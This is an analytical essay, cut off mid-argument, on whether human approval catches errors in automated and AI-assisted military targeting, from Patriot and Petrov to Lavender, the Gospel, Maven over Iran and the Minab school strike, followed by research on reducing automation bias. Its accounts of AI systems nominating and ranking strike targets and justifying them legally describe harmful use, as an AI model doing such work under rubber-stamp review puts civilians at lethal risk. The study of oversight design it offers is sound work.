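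The Army later found a way to hold the system's fire without the drawbacks of putting the launchers on standby. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes this setting, called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. With it, the director near Karbala could have prepared to fire without also agreeing to fire.

Other changes were meant to give crews better information. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links between battalion command posts and higher headquarters, and software that classifies aircraft and missiles better. Instructors began to teach with incidents like those of 2003 and to show crews how to question the system's classifications. The senior British officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off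 and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. With that warning, the Tornado's crew would have known to follow the existing procedures for flying without IFF.

Hawley was less impressed by how the Army developed the crews' expertise. His team ran a successful demonstration of training built around deliberate practice, and Patriot units gained access to the extra equipment. But the Army made little attempt to reorganise its training, and it kept moving people to new jobs before they had mastered their old ones. During a 2006 test of new software, he saw mistakes similar to those made in the war. In 2017 he reported that they still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

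Under Weapon Safe, explicit consent adds little if the person giving it cannot tell a good track from a bad one. Hawley complained that officials considered the older requirement for "positive human control" met if there was "a warm body" at the controls. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

He advises crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely, rather than always distrust it. In an attack by many missiles at once, operators who insist on controlling every engagement could be overwhelmed, which he considers the opposite of the failure in Iraq.

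The problem extends beyond the Army and beyond 2003. In December 2024, the crew of a US Navy cruiser mistook a Navy jet for an anti-ship missile and shot it down, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

People who argue for keeping humans in control of weapons often cite Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a new satellite system for detecting American missile launches. Three weeks earlier, Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018), the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people, and was on alert for retaliation.

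Just after midnight, Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more launches. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov explained his reasons in interviews after the Cold War. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground-based radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected missiles so soon after launch. He was still not certain. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", and he later put the odds of a false alarm at about even.

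Petrov doubted the satellite's report of five missiles because it did not fit what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably begin. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw nothing that conflicted with their expectations. Their system showed a single missile flying straight at a radar, which is what an anti-radiation attack looks like, and their training had given them no reason to think the software might be wrong.

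He also had more time than the Patriot crew, who had a minute at most. A missile launched from the United States would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive. His superiors needed an answer well before that, but he could spend some minutes on the telephone and ask what the other sensors showed.

Petrov's job made it easier for him to act on doubt. He assessed and reported warnings but did not control any missiles, and he could report a false alarm. If he had wrongly dismissed a real attack, radar would probably have detected the warheads some minutes later, before most of them landed, though leaders would have lost critical minutes to respond. If he had wrongly confirmed an attack, senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide what to do. The Patriot crew, by contrast, made the last decision before launch and believed that hesitation could kill them.

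### Successes that people remember

Petrov's decision shows that a person can reject a machine's confident warning under extreme pressure, but not how often people do so. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, as professional soldiers used to following orders, would have passed the warning on. If he was right, catching the false alarm depended on who happened to be on shift, and the approval step itself was unlikely to catch such errors.

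Nuclear false alarms are an especially biased sample. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack because somebody had fed test data into the live system. Officers checked radar and satellite reports, which showed no attack, and stood down. Human review succeeded again, but if someone had made the opposite decision and a war had followed, few people might have survived to record it. A list of such incidents would therefore consist mostly of successes whether the true catch rate was high or low.

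The Patriot cases have the reverse bias, because a wrongful launch leaves wreckage and leads to an inquiry, while a crew that correctly ignores a false track may leave only a log entry. Crews probably did this many times. The television reporter Robert Riggs, who travelled with a Patriot battery, said that crews saw false missile tracks during the war. Some matched nothing in the sky and others were American aircraft, according to *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). Most of these tracks evidently did not lead to a launch, though it is unclear how often a person prevented one.

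The 18 per cent figure is therefore the share of engagements that were wrong, not the share of the system's errors that crews caught. Crews would have caught half of the errors if they had rejected two other false tracks that the system was ready to engage, and 90 per cent if they had rejected 18.

Any count that includes Petrov should also include the Korean airliner, which the same branch of the Soviet military shot down in the same month. A fighter pilot followed the airliner closely enough to see its lights, but his commanders had decided it was a spy plane and ordered him to fire.

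People can also introduce an error that the machine did not make. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, while crew members had reported that it was descending towards them. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part. The captain approved the launch based on his crew's reports, although the correct altitude was available from the ship's computers.

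## What is known about human approval of AI-assisted targets in Gaza and Iran?

Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published anything about its use of AI in targeting comparable to the official inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes, which gave enough detail for outsiders to follow what the crews saw and did. For Gaza, the evidence consists of Israeli officers' lectures and press releases, mostly anonymous testimony from soldiers, and the army's denials. For Iran, American officials have given figures for speed and volume but have said very little about human review.

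### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is Israeli software that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, it searches intercepted messages, satellite footage and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank".

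Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the Gospel software produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023, less than four weeks into the war, the army announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The software probably learns the traits of people the army already suspects, then looks for the same traits in everyone else (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Sharing a chat group with a suspected militant can raise a score, and so can repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which people in a war zone often have to do. Officers reportedly set the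 score above which a person becomes a target.

In a February 2023 presentation, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch, which drew partly on this presentation, believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. It could not document when and where the army used such tools in the current war.

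### Twenty seconds for each name

+972 Magazine based its account of the approval step on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said Lavender was at first only an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its nominations by hand and found it had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. The army then approved its lists for general use. At its peak, the software marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

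The officers said that one check remained for targets considered junior. A reviewer had to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and felt he contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval".

B. spent only 20 seconds on each target because he had one thing to check, and listening to a voice was usually enough. Those 20 seconds have become the best-known figure in the debate, but they don't show that he was short of time, since sixty targets at that rate take 20 minutes.

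More time would not have improved that check much. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check could catch a mistake only if the phone had passed to a woman. If two in ten wrongly marked people were women, review would catch 20 per cent of the errors and lower the error rate from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

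The approval also came before the army knew when it would attack. Tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a marked person entered the family home, and aircraft often bombed the house at night. +972 Magazine reports several cases in which the target was not in the house when the bombs fell, because nobody had verified his location in real time. In theory, somebody could have used the time between approval and attack to check again.

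The 10 per cent error rate is less reliable than it looks. The sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which runs a government as well as an armed wing, and one source said that the training data had included civil defence workers. B. also said that commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that the army lowered the threshold for attack on days when too few people scored high enough. Lowering the threshold adds people whom the software identified with less confidence, so the error rate probably rose. None of the officers mentioned a second sample.

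At its peak, the software had marked 37,000 people, but it is not known how many of them the army attacked. Ten per cent of 37,000 is therefore not a count of people killed by mistake.

The officers' accounts also differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Others said the general approval came about two weeks into the war and the lists grew for weeks afterwards. They may have served in different units, or misremembered.

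### What the army denies

The Israel Defense Forces sent the Guardian a statement rejecting much of this. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives the army could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Commanders must also weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike.

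In its statement, the IDF denies having any AI that picks out militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 officer's talk at Tel Aviv University the year before, which described something very similar. The IDF might mean that the software only produces a score and a person makes the identification, but a score of this kind is a prediction.

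The claim about individual assessment conflicts with what the officers said. Two of them told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks, the army allowed a strike on any suspected junior militant if it was expected to kill no more than a fixed number of civilians. One officer gave the limit as 15 and the other as 20. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again.

The rest of the denial is about what directives require, so it could be accurate even if some units ignored them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. No one disputes that people approved the targets. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, and B. describes doing so himself. The disagreement is over what the officer had to know before signing.

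*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

### Three minutes or five hours

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. It describes a targeting centre where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the early days of the war. They took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender.

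If all 300 had worked eight hours a day and done nothing but vet targets, they could have got through Lavender's 37,000 names in less than a day at three minutes each, but would have needed 11 weeks at five hours each. A commander who wanted thousands of targets within days could not have had the thorough check for all of them.

Two of the Post's sources said analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender, until the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. This supports +972 Magazine's account, although some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets.

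The soldier also described software that gave reviewers an estimate of how many people remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It divided the number of phones connected to a nearby mobile mast by the number of people who normally lived in the district, and showed a green light if the result was 25 per cent or less. A green light was enough to send the building to a commander for a decision.

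The soldier objected that this ignored children without phones and phones that were switched off or had no power. Suppose 600 of a district's 1,000 residents are still there, but only 240 of their phones are on. The software would report 24 per cent occupancy and show green, although the true figure is 60 per cent. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, as Human Rights Watch notes, so the software would have underestimated occupancy for many buildings at once. A commander who saw only the light could not have noticed the error. The IDF told the Post that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

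According to a former senior official, senior commanders also received reports that did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. The official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew. In the experiment by Shereshevsky and his colleagues, Israeli soldiers were more cautious about a machine's nominations than about an officer's. Commanders who did not know the source of a finding could not apply such caution.

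### Deference or orders

In a footnote to the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues question whether officers simply deferred to a machine. They think the first reports were probably wrong to say that people had only seconds to decide. They also think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted as part of Israel's rules of engagement.

They cite the Post's investigation, but it supports them only in part. It reported vetting that could take five hours, which contradicts the idea that every decision took seconds. But it also reported strikes without corroboration and periods when being male was enough for approval, which are consistent with that idea. The footnote's claim about commanders has much better support, including from +972 Magazine's own sources. They said the army asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. One said the army treated mistakes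 "statistically", and another defended this, arguing that an officer's time was worth using only on senior commanders.

An officer who follows such an instruction is not clearly showing automation bias. B. knew the reported error rate and relied on the software as much as his superiors wanted. Whether they should have accepted that rate is a moral and legal question about how many people an army may kill by mistake.

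If deference was the main problem, the approval step failed because reviewers could have refused wrong nominations and did not. Better training, a different screen or more time might then help. If the rules were the main problem, the approval step worked as commanders intended, which was to confirm one fact and record a signature. Training would then achieve little, because nothing a reviewer learned about a man would be grounds for refusing him. Commanders determined the number of wrong attacks when they set the cut-off score, the number of sources and the permitted number of civilian deaths. They set each of these once for thousands of targets, so a useful check would have had to apply to those decisions. An investigator would also have to start with those commanders, and B.'s signature would be weak evidence of responsibility.

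The two readings overlap. B. said officers checked for mix-ups at first but stopped because the system was right most of the time. Participants in the flight experiments also checked less when the automation was consistently reliable. In Gaza, however, skipping the check reportedly became official procedure, much as the US Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the software.

The IDF's records could help distinguish between these explanations. If the share of errors that reviewers caught fell suddenly when the army reduced the required sources from two to one, the rule change was responsible. If it declined gradually while the rules stayed the same, reviewers had probably grown complacent.

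### Maven over Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours were ten times what US forces could have managed before the Maven Smart System. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that officials put the total at 13,000 airstrikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Pentagon users were getting through 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. That figure shows heavy use but not what people used the model for.

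The model was Claude, made by Anthropic, which was then in its dispute with the Pentagon. Accounts of what Claude and the rest of Maven did come mostly from newspaper reports, two of which The Decoder summarises. According to the Washington Post, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that it also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, confirmed part of this at a Palantir conference in March. According to the Arms Control Association, he said Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated plans with attack routes and munitions.

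If the Guardian is right about the legal reasoning, a reviewer would get the proposed target and weapon and the legal justification from the same system, and would need outside information to question any of them.

The statement that Maven "helped strike 1,000 targets" does not show that the software found all of them. American staff had probably listed many Iranian bases years earlier, and Maven may only have ranked them or matched them with aircraft. The average of one target every 86 seconds over 24 hours also doesn't show how long anyone spent on review, because commanders can approve planned targets days before an attack and many people can work in parallel.

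Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, is the main public source on who approved the strikes and how much time the software saved. He said in March that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. He also said that AI could turn processes that had taken hours or even days "into seconds", but he was describing processes in general, not the time a reviewer had. Kahn and colleagues, citing a press report, write that senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

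There appears to be no public figure for how many people reviewed the targets. The closest evidence comes from earlier exercises, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the overall performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. If each cell had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, with everyone working 12 hours, the 20 people would have about 14 minutes of staff time per target, and the 2,000 would have 24 hours. This is not an estimate for Iran, because Central Command had far more than 20 people. The exercises also do not show whether the smaller cell would have caught as many wrong nominations, because they compared only overall performance.

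Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. These figures suggest that people had something to contribute at the time, but Maven has changed a great deal since, and an object it mislabels does not necessarily become a target nomination.

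Several outsiders doubt that human review kept up with AI-assisted targeting. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Newsweek that operators' time to review targets was "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The advocacy group ARI said more cautiously in April that it was unclear whether analysts had the ability and capacity to assess the recommendations, and the public evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

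By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The Israeli army also ran short of targets, and B. said it responded by lowering Lavender's threshold. There are no reports that US commanders lowered their standards, but an investigator would have good reason to compare the evidence for early and late targets.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died, while O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children.

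The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its site had once been part of their base, according to The New York Times (2026). Just Security gives evidence that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States was known to be using in the war. A video shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval facility next door that day, and experts matched photographs of missile fragments to a Tomahawk.

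A preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found that American forces were likely responsible for the strike. The central mistake was an outdated entry in the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) target data, which still listed the building as military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019. Nobody involved in the strike saw the note, because the system that held it was not connected to the one that held the target list.

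A person caught the error about seven years before the attack, but the correction never reached the people who approved the target. If they checked the nomination against the DIA's entry, the two would have matched. This is the same common-cause failure as in the example of the clinic that a database lists as a barracks.

Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to the school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources for its title claim and says early speculation about AI was wrong. O'Connor, writing in November, calls the strike AI-linked and refers to media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Central Command declined in March to comment on AI's role.

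The reported findings establish that a database was out of date and a note was lost, both of which could have happened without AI. To show over-reliance, an investigator would need evidence that someone accepted Maven's output when they would otherwise have checked further, and no such evidence is public. The pace of the first day may have left less time to re-examine old entries, or the software may have ranked an outdated entry highly, but there is no published finding of either. People briefed on the inquiry told the Times in March that investigators had not yet established why the military used old data and who had failed to verify it.

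Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike broke the laws of war and was more than "a blameless mistake", because the military had to take all feasible precautions. Looking for newer information about a building seems feasible when an attack is planned in advance, though it is not public how long this target had been on the list.

The military had also lost some of the staff who might have helped. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Hegseth sharply cut it soon after taking the job, according to Michigan Public (2026). No one can know whether a fully staffed office would have found the 2019 note.

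Minab is the best-documented case, but probably not the only one. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military target, while the New York Times and others reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. The Arms Control Association notes that critics attributed such damage to over-reliance on AI. Damage alone does not show that a reviewer approved a mistaken target nomination, because a destroyed civilian building may have been misidentified, hit as collateral damage in a lawful strike, or in use by Iranian forces.

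Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software is well suited to searching every database for a forgotten note, but how useful it is depends on whether it can reach the systems that were disconnected in February.

### The missing records

An auditor needs three figures to judge whether an approval step filters out errors: the share of nominations that were wrong, the share that reviewers refused, and the share of approved targets that were wrong. From these, the auditor can calculate the share of wrong nominations that reviewers caught and the share of correct ones they refused. Decision times and staff numbers would help explain the result.

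| Record | Gaza | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nominations that were wrong | About 10% in one sample, according to unnamed officers | Not public |
| Share of nominations refused | Not public | Not public |
| Share of approved targets that were wrong | Not public | Not public |
| Time per decision | 20 seconds, or three minutes to five hours, according to unnamed sources | Not public |
| Number of reviewers | About 300 soldiers at one centre, many of them vetting targets, according to the Post | Not public |
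| Inquiries into particular strikes | The IDF says it examines exceptional incidents | Preliminary findings on Minab reached the press |

An army could easily collect some of these figures, since targeting software could log who opened a nomination, how long they had it open, and what they decided. A refusal rate on its own would mean little, but a rate of zero over thousands of nominations would show that review had filtered out nothing.

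It is harder to find out which decisions were correct, because a strike may destroy both the building and the evidence. After a refusal, the army usually has no reason to investigate, so a reviewer who wrongly spared a missile launcher may never learn of the mistake. The Israeli officers said that staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's nominations by hand. An army could do the same with a random sample of approved and refused targets, using information that the original reviewers did not have.

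Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, an army cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

In March, the Pentagon opened an investigation into the Minab school strike and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

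## What makes a reviewer more likely to catch a wrong recommendation?

An army can try to raise the share of wrong recommendations its reviewers catch even if it does not know that share, and it controls more of the conditions they work under than most employers do. Kahn points out that militaries can shape how people use a system through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. However, almost all measurements of what helps reviewers catch errors come from civilian tasks such as diagnosis and baggage screening. No military appears to have published a test of these remedies on people who approve targets.

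### Answering before the machine does

Reviewers who form a view before they see the software's answer have something to compare it with. Designers can delay the recommendation or make reviewers commit to an answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that such "cognitive forcing" reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three versions of cognitive forcing did not reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people who dislike effortful thinking.

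People who commit to an answer before seeing AI feedback can still abandon it later. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays first, but wrong AI feedback then lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

A stricter design never shows people the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested one such design in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. One person and the AI answer separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. On average this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice and letting them decide. The second person was needed in 20 to 49 per cent of cases,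 depending on the dataset.

As an approval step, the design has a serious drawback that this average does not show. When the AI wrongly contradicted people who could see its advice, they rejected the advice 80 per cent of the time. The tie-breakers went against the AI in only 47 per cent of such cases, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the AI when working alone. The design did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time and people who saw its advice rejected too much of it.

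Breaking ties this way gives the software a vote. An army could keep the separate judgments but take away the vote, so that a target goes forward only if the reviewer has independently reached the same answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and that each person, working alone, judges 80 per cent of both the wrong and the correct ones accurately. If people and software err independently, the two rules compare as follows:

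| If the reviewer and the software disagree | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets refused |
|---|---|---|
| A second person breaks the tie | 36 | 36 |
| The reviewer's refusal stands | 20 | 180 |

The tie-break produces 928 correct decisions and the veto produces 800. The tie-break would therefore score higher on overall accuracy, although it lets through almost twice as many wrong targets. Which rule is better depends on how much worse it is to attack a wrong target than to spare a correct one.

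Judging first is also harder to arrange in targeting than in a clinic. Everyone who attends a screening clinic has a scan, but a reviewer asked to assess a particular building knows that something has flagged it. Staff could mix in unflagged buildings, but that would take more time. Reviewers may resent the extra work too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, the versions that reduced over-reliance most were often ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Reviewers with a long queue would have good reason to ask for the extra steps to be removed.

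### Evidence the software did not use

An independent judgment is worth more if the reviewer has information the software lacks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that part of the gain probably came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This advantage shrinks as models can answer more questions correctly, but a reviewer with this morning's drone footage still has an advantage over software that has only last month's.

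But people can use a second source badly. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants checked a model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. A reviewer who opens the drone footage to confirm a nomination may likewise notice mainly what supports the nomination.

Reviewers may be more likely to catch a wrong nomination if they ask for the case against it. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and a model that was right about 75 per cent of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better on questions the model had got wrong, but had no overall advantage. In targeting, a similar display might lead reviewers to catch more wrong nominations but also to refuse more correct ones.

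A separate source also has to be easy to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Reviewers would probably catch fewer wrong recommendations if targeting software let them approve a strike with one click but required a written form to refuse one.

Reviewers may also stop consulting the second source as they come to trust the software. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI less relied more on the underlying evidence, though the link was weak. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

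### Explanations

Having the software explain its recommendations requires no extra staff or sensors, but it may not help reviewers catch errors. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found that people tend to trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable. That extra trust does not help reviewers catch errors unless it is limited to correct recommendations.

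*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that the more an explanation convinced people that a language model was right, the worse they became at spotting its wrong answers. The explanations people rated most helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer were written afterwards, independently of its reasoning.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, showing more of a system's workings did not clearly help either. An aid advised participants to manoeuvre left or right, and was wrong in eight trials. People with the more transparent version followed the wrong advice 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two groups together had served as an approval step, they would have caught 43 per cent of the wrong recommendations and refused 25 per cent of the correct ones.

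*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, that suggest explanations reduce over-reliance on AI only when checking its answer takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch. An explanation that says a building is a barracks because army trucks were parked in its north yard on Tuesday meets this condition, since the reviewer can open Tuesday's image and look for the trucks. An explanation such as "activity consistent with military use" does not, because it doesn't tell the reviewer what to look for.

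### Practice on known failures

Reviewers who know where the software tends to fail can spend their limited time checking those cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases the system is known to get wrong. Tests of Patriot had revealed misclassifications, but the US Army did not include them in the crews' training.

Practice on failures can also make people distrust the software in general. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI that made errors in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of cases. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. If target reviewers behave similarly, training only on failures could lead them to reject correct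 nominations too. Trainers would need to include plenty of cases where the software was right and show how these differ from the cases where it was wrong.

### Planted errors

Many airports test their baggage screeners during normal shifts. Software inserts stored pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. At many airports in Europe, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

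Planted targets may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding trials with a known target and immediate feedback raised detection of the other targets from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the added trials. In another experiment, a letter that never appeared in those trials became no easier to find. If an army planted only mislabelled vehicles, its reviewers might therefore get better at spotting those but no better at noticing that a building listed as a barracks was now a clinic.

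The fakes also have to be convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport had found 88 per cent of the planted threats, but that figure may partly reflect how easily they recognised fakes.

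Planted errors are more dangerous in targeting than at an airport. If a reviewer approves a false nomination, something has to stop the order before it reaches an aircrew. An army could build an automatic block, but that would add another part that might fail. It could instead run the tests on a separate copy of the system, but reviewers might guess that nothing was at stake. Stressing missed errors too heavily can also cause false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography task in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report one. Target reviewers who received such feedback might refuse too many correct nominations.

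### Time limits, caps and second reviewers

A minimum review time prevents the fastest approvals, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers use the time to check the recommendation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists small delays, such as an extra click, among the measures that can reduce reliance on AI. But forced delays did not help people find rare items, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help either.

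A cap on nominations per reviewer has a better rationale, because it removes the queue that makes people hurry. Nobody appears to have tested one directly, so the support for it comes from the queueing arithmetic and from experiments with hurried searches, such as the one with luggage X-rays. Under a cap, the army misses some correct targets, and commanders will be most tempted to lift it during heavy fighting, when reviewers are likely to be most tired.

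Adding a second reviewer works better if that person cannot see what the first one decided. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated medical images for rare targets, either alone or as one of two successive inspectors. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither put in less effort than people working alone, and together they found more targets but raised more false alarms. Second inspectors who could see the marks spent significantly less time searching, though these pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

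A second person does not always improve the supervision of automation. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which crews of two noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, people checked the automated system less often when they worked in pairs, and in one experiment a pair together checked about as much as one person alone. Officers in an approval chain may also check less if they can see the previous officer's signature. Hiding the signature takes no extra staff time. A second full review doubles the staff time and adds little if both reviewers depend on the same faulty data.

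### Permission to refuse

Sometimes a reviewer needs more information before approving or refusing a nomination, but AI advice seems to make people less willing to admit that they don't know enough to decide. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment about 35 per cent of the time without advice and about 1 per cent of the time with it. Paying people with advice for correct answers raised their rate only to 7 per cent. In several of the experiments, however, payment made people more likely to override the AI, which improved their accuracy.

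Reviewers in a headquarters may have the opposite incentive if their superiors count approved targets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career when an organisation measures throughput. The principle is sensible, but its effect on the catch rate is unknown. An army could apply it by leaving approval counts out of performance reports and by having someone other than the commander who wants the target handle any complaint about a refusal. This protection could also make refusing the safe choice for a reviewer who has not looked properly, so the army would need to check whether refusals were correct.

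### How a military could measure its own review

Testers could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting nominations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers refuse. They would also need to plant nominations that separate evidence has confirmed as correct, both to measure how often reviewers refuse those and to keep reviewers from assuming that every planted nomination is wrong. The wrong nominations should match the software's real failures, including outdated records and civilians near a valid target. Testers would then repeat the count on quiet and busy days.

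The share of nominations refused cannot replace these measurements. Suppose that 10 per cent of nominations are wrong and that a headquarters gets the following results as its workload grows:

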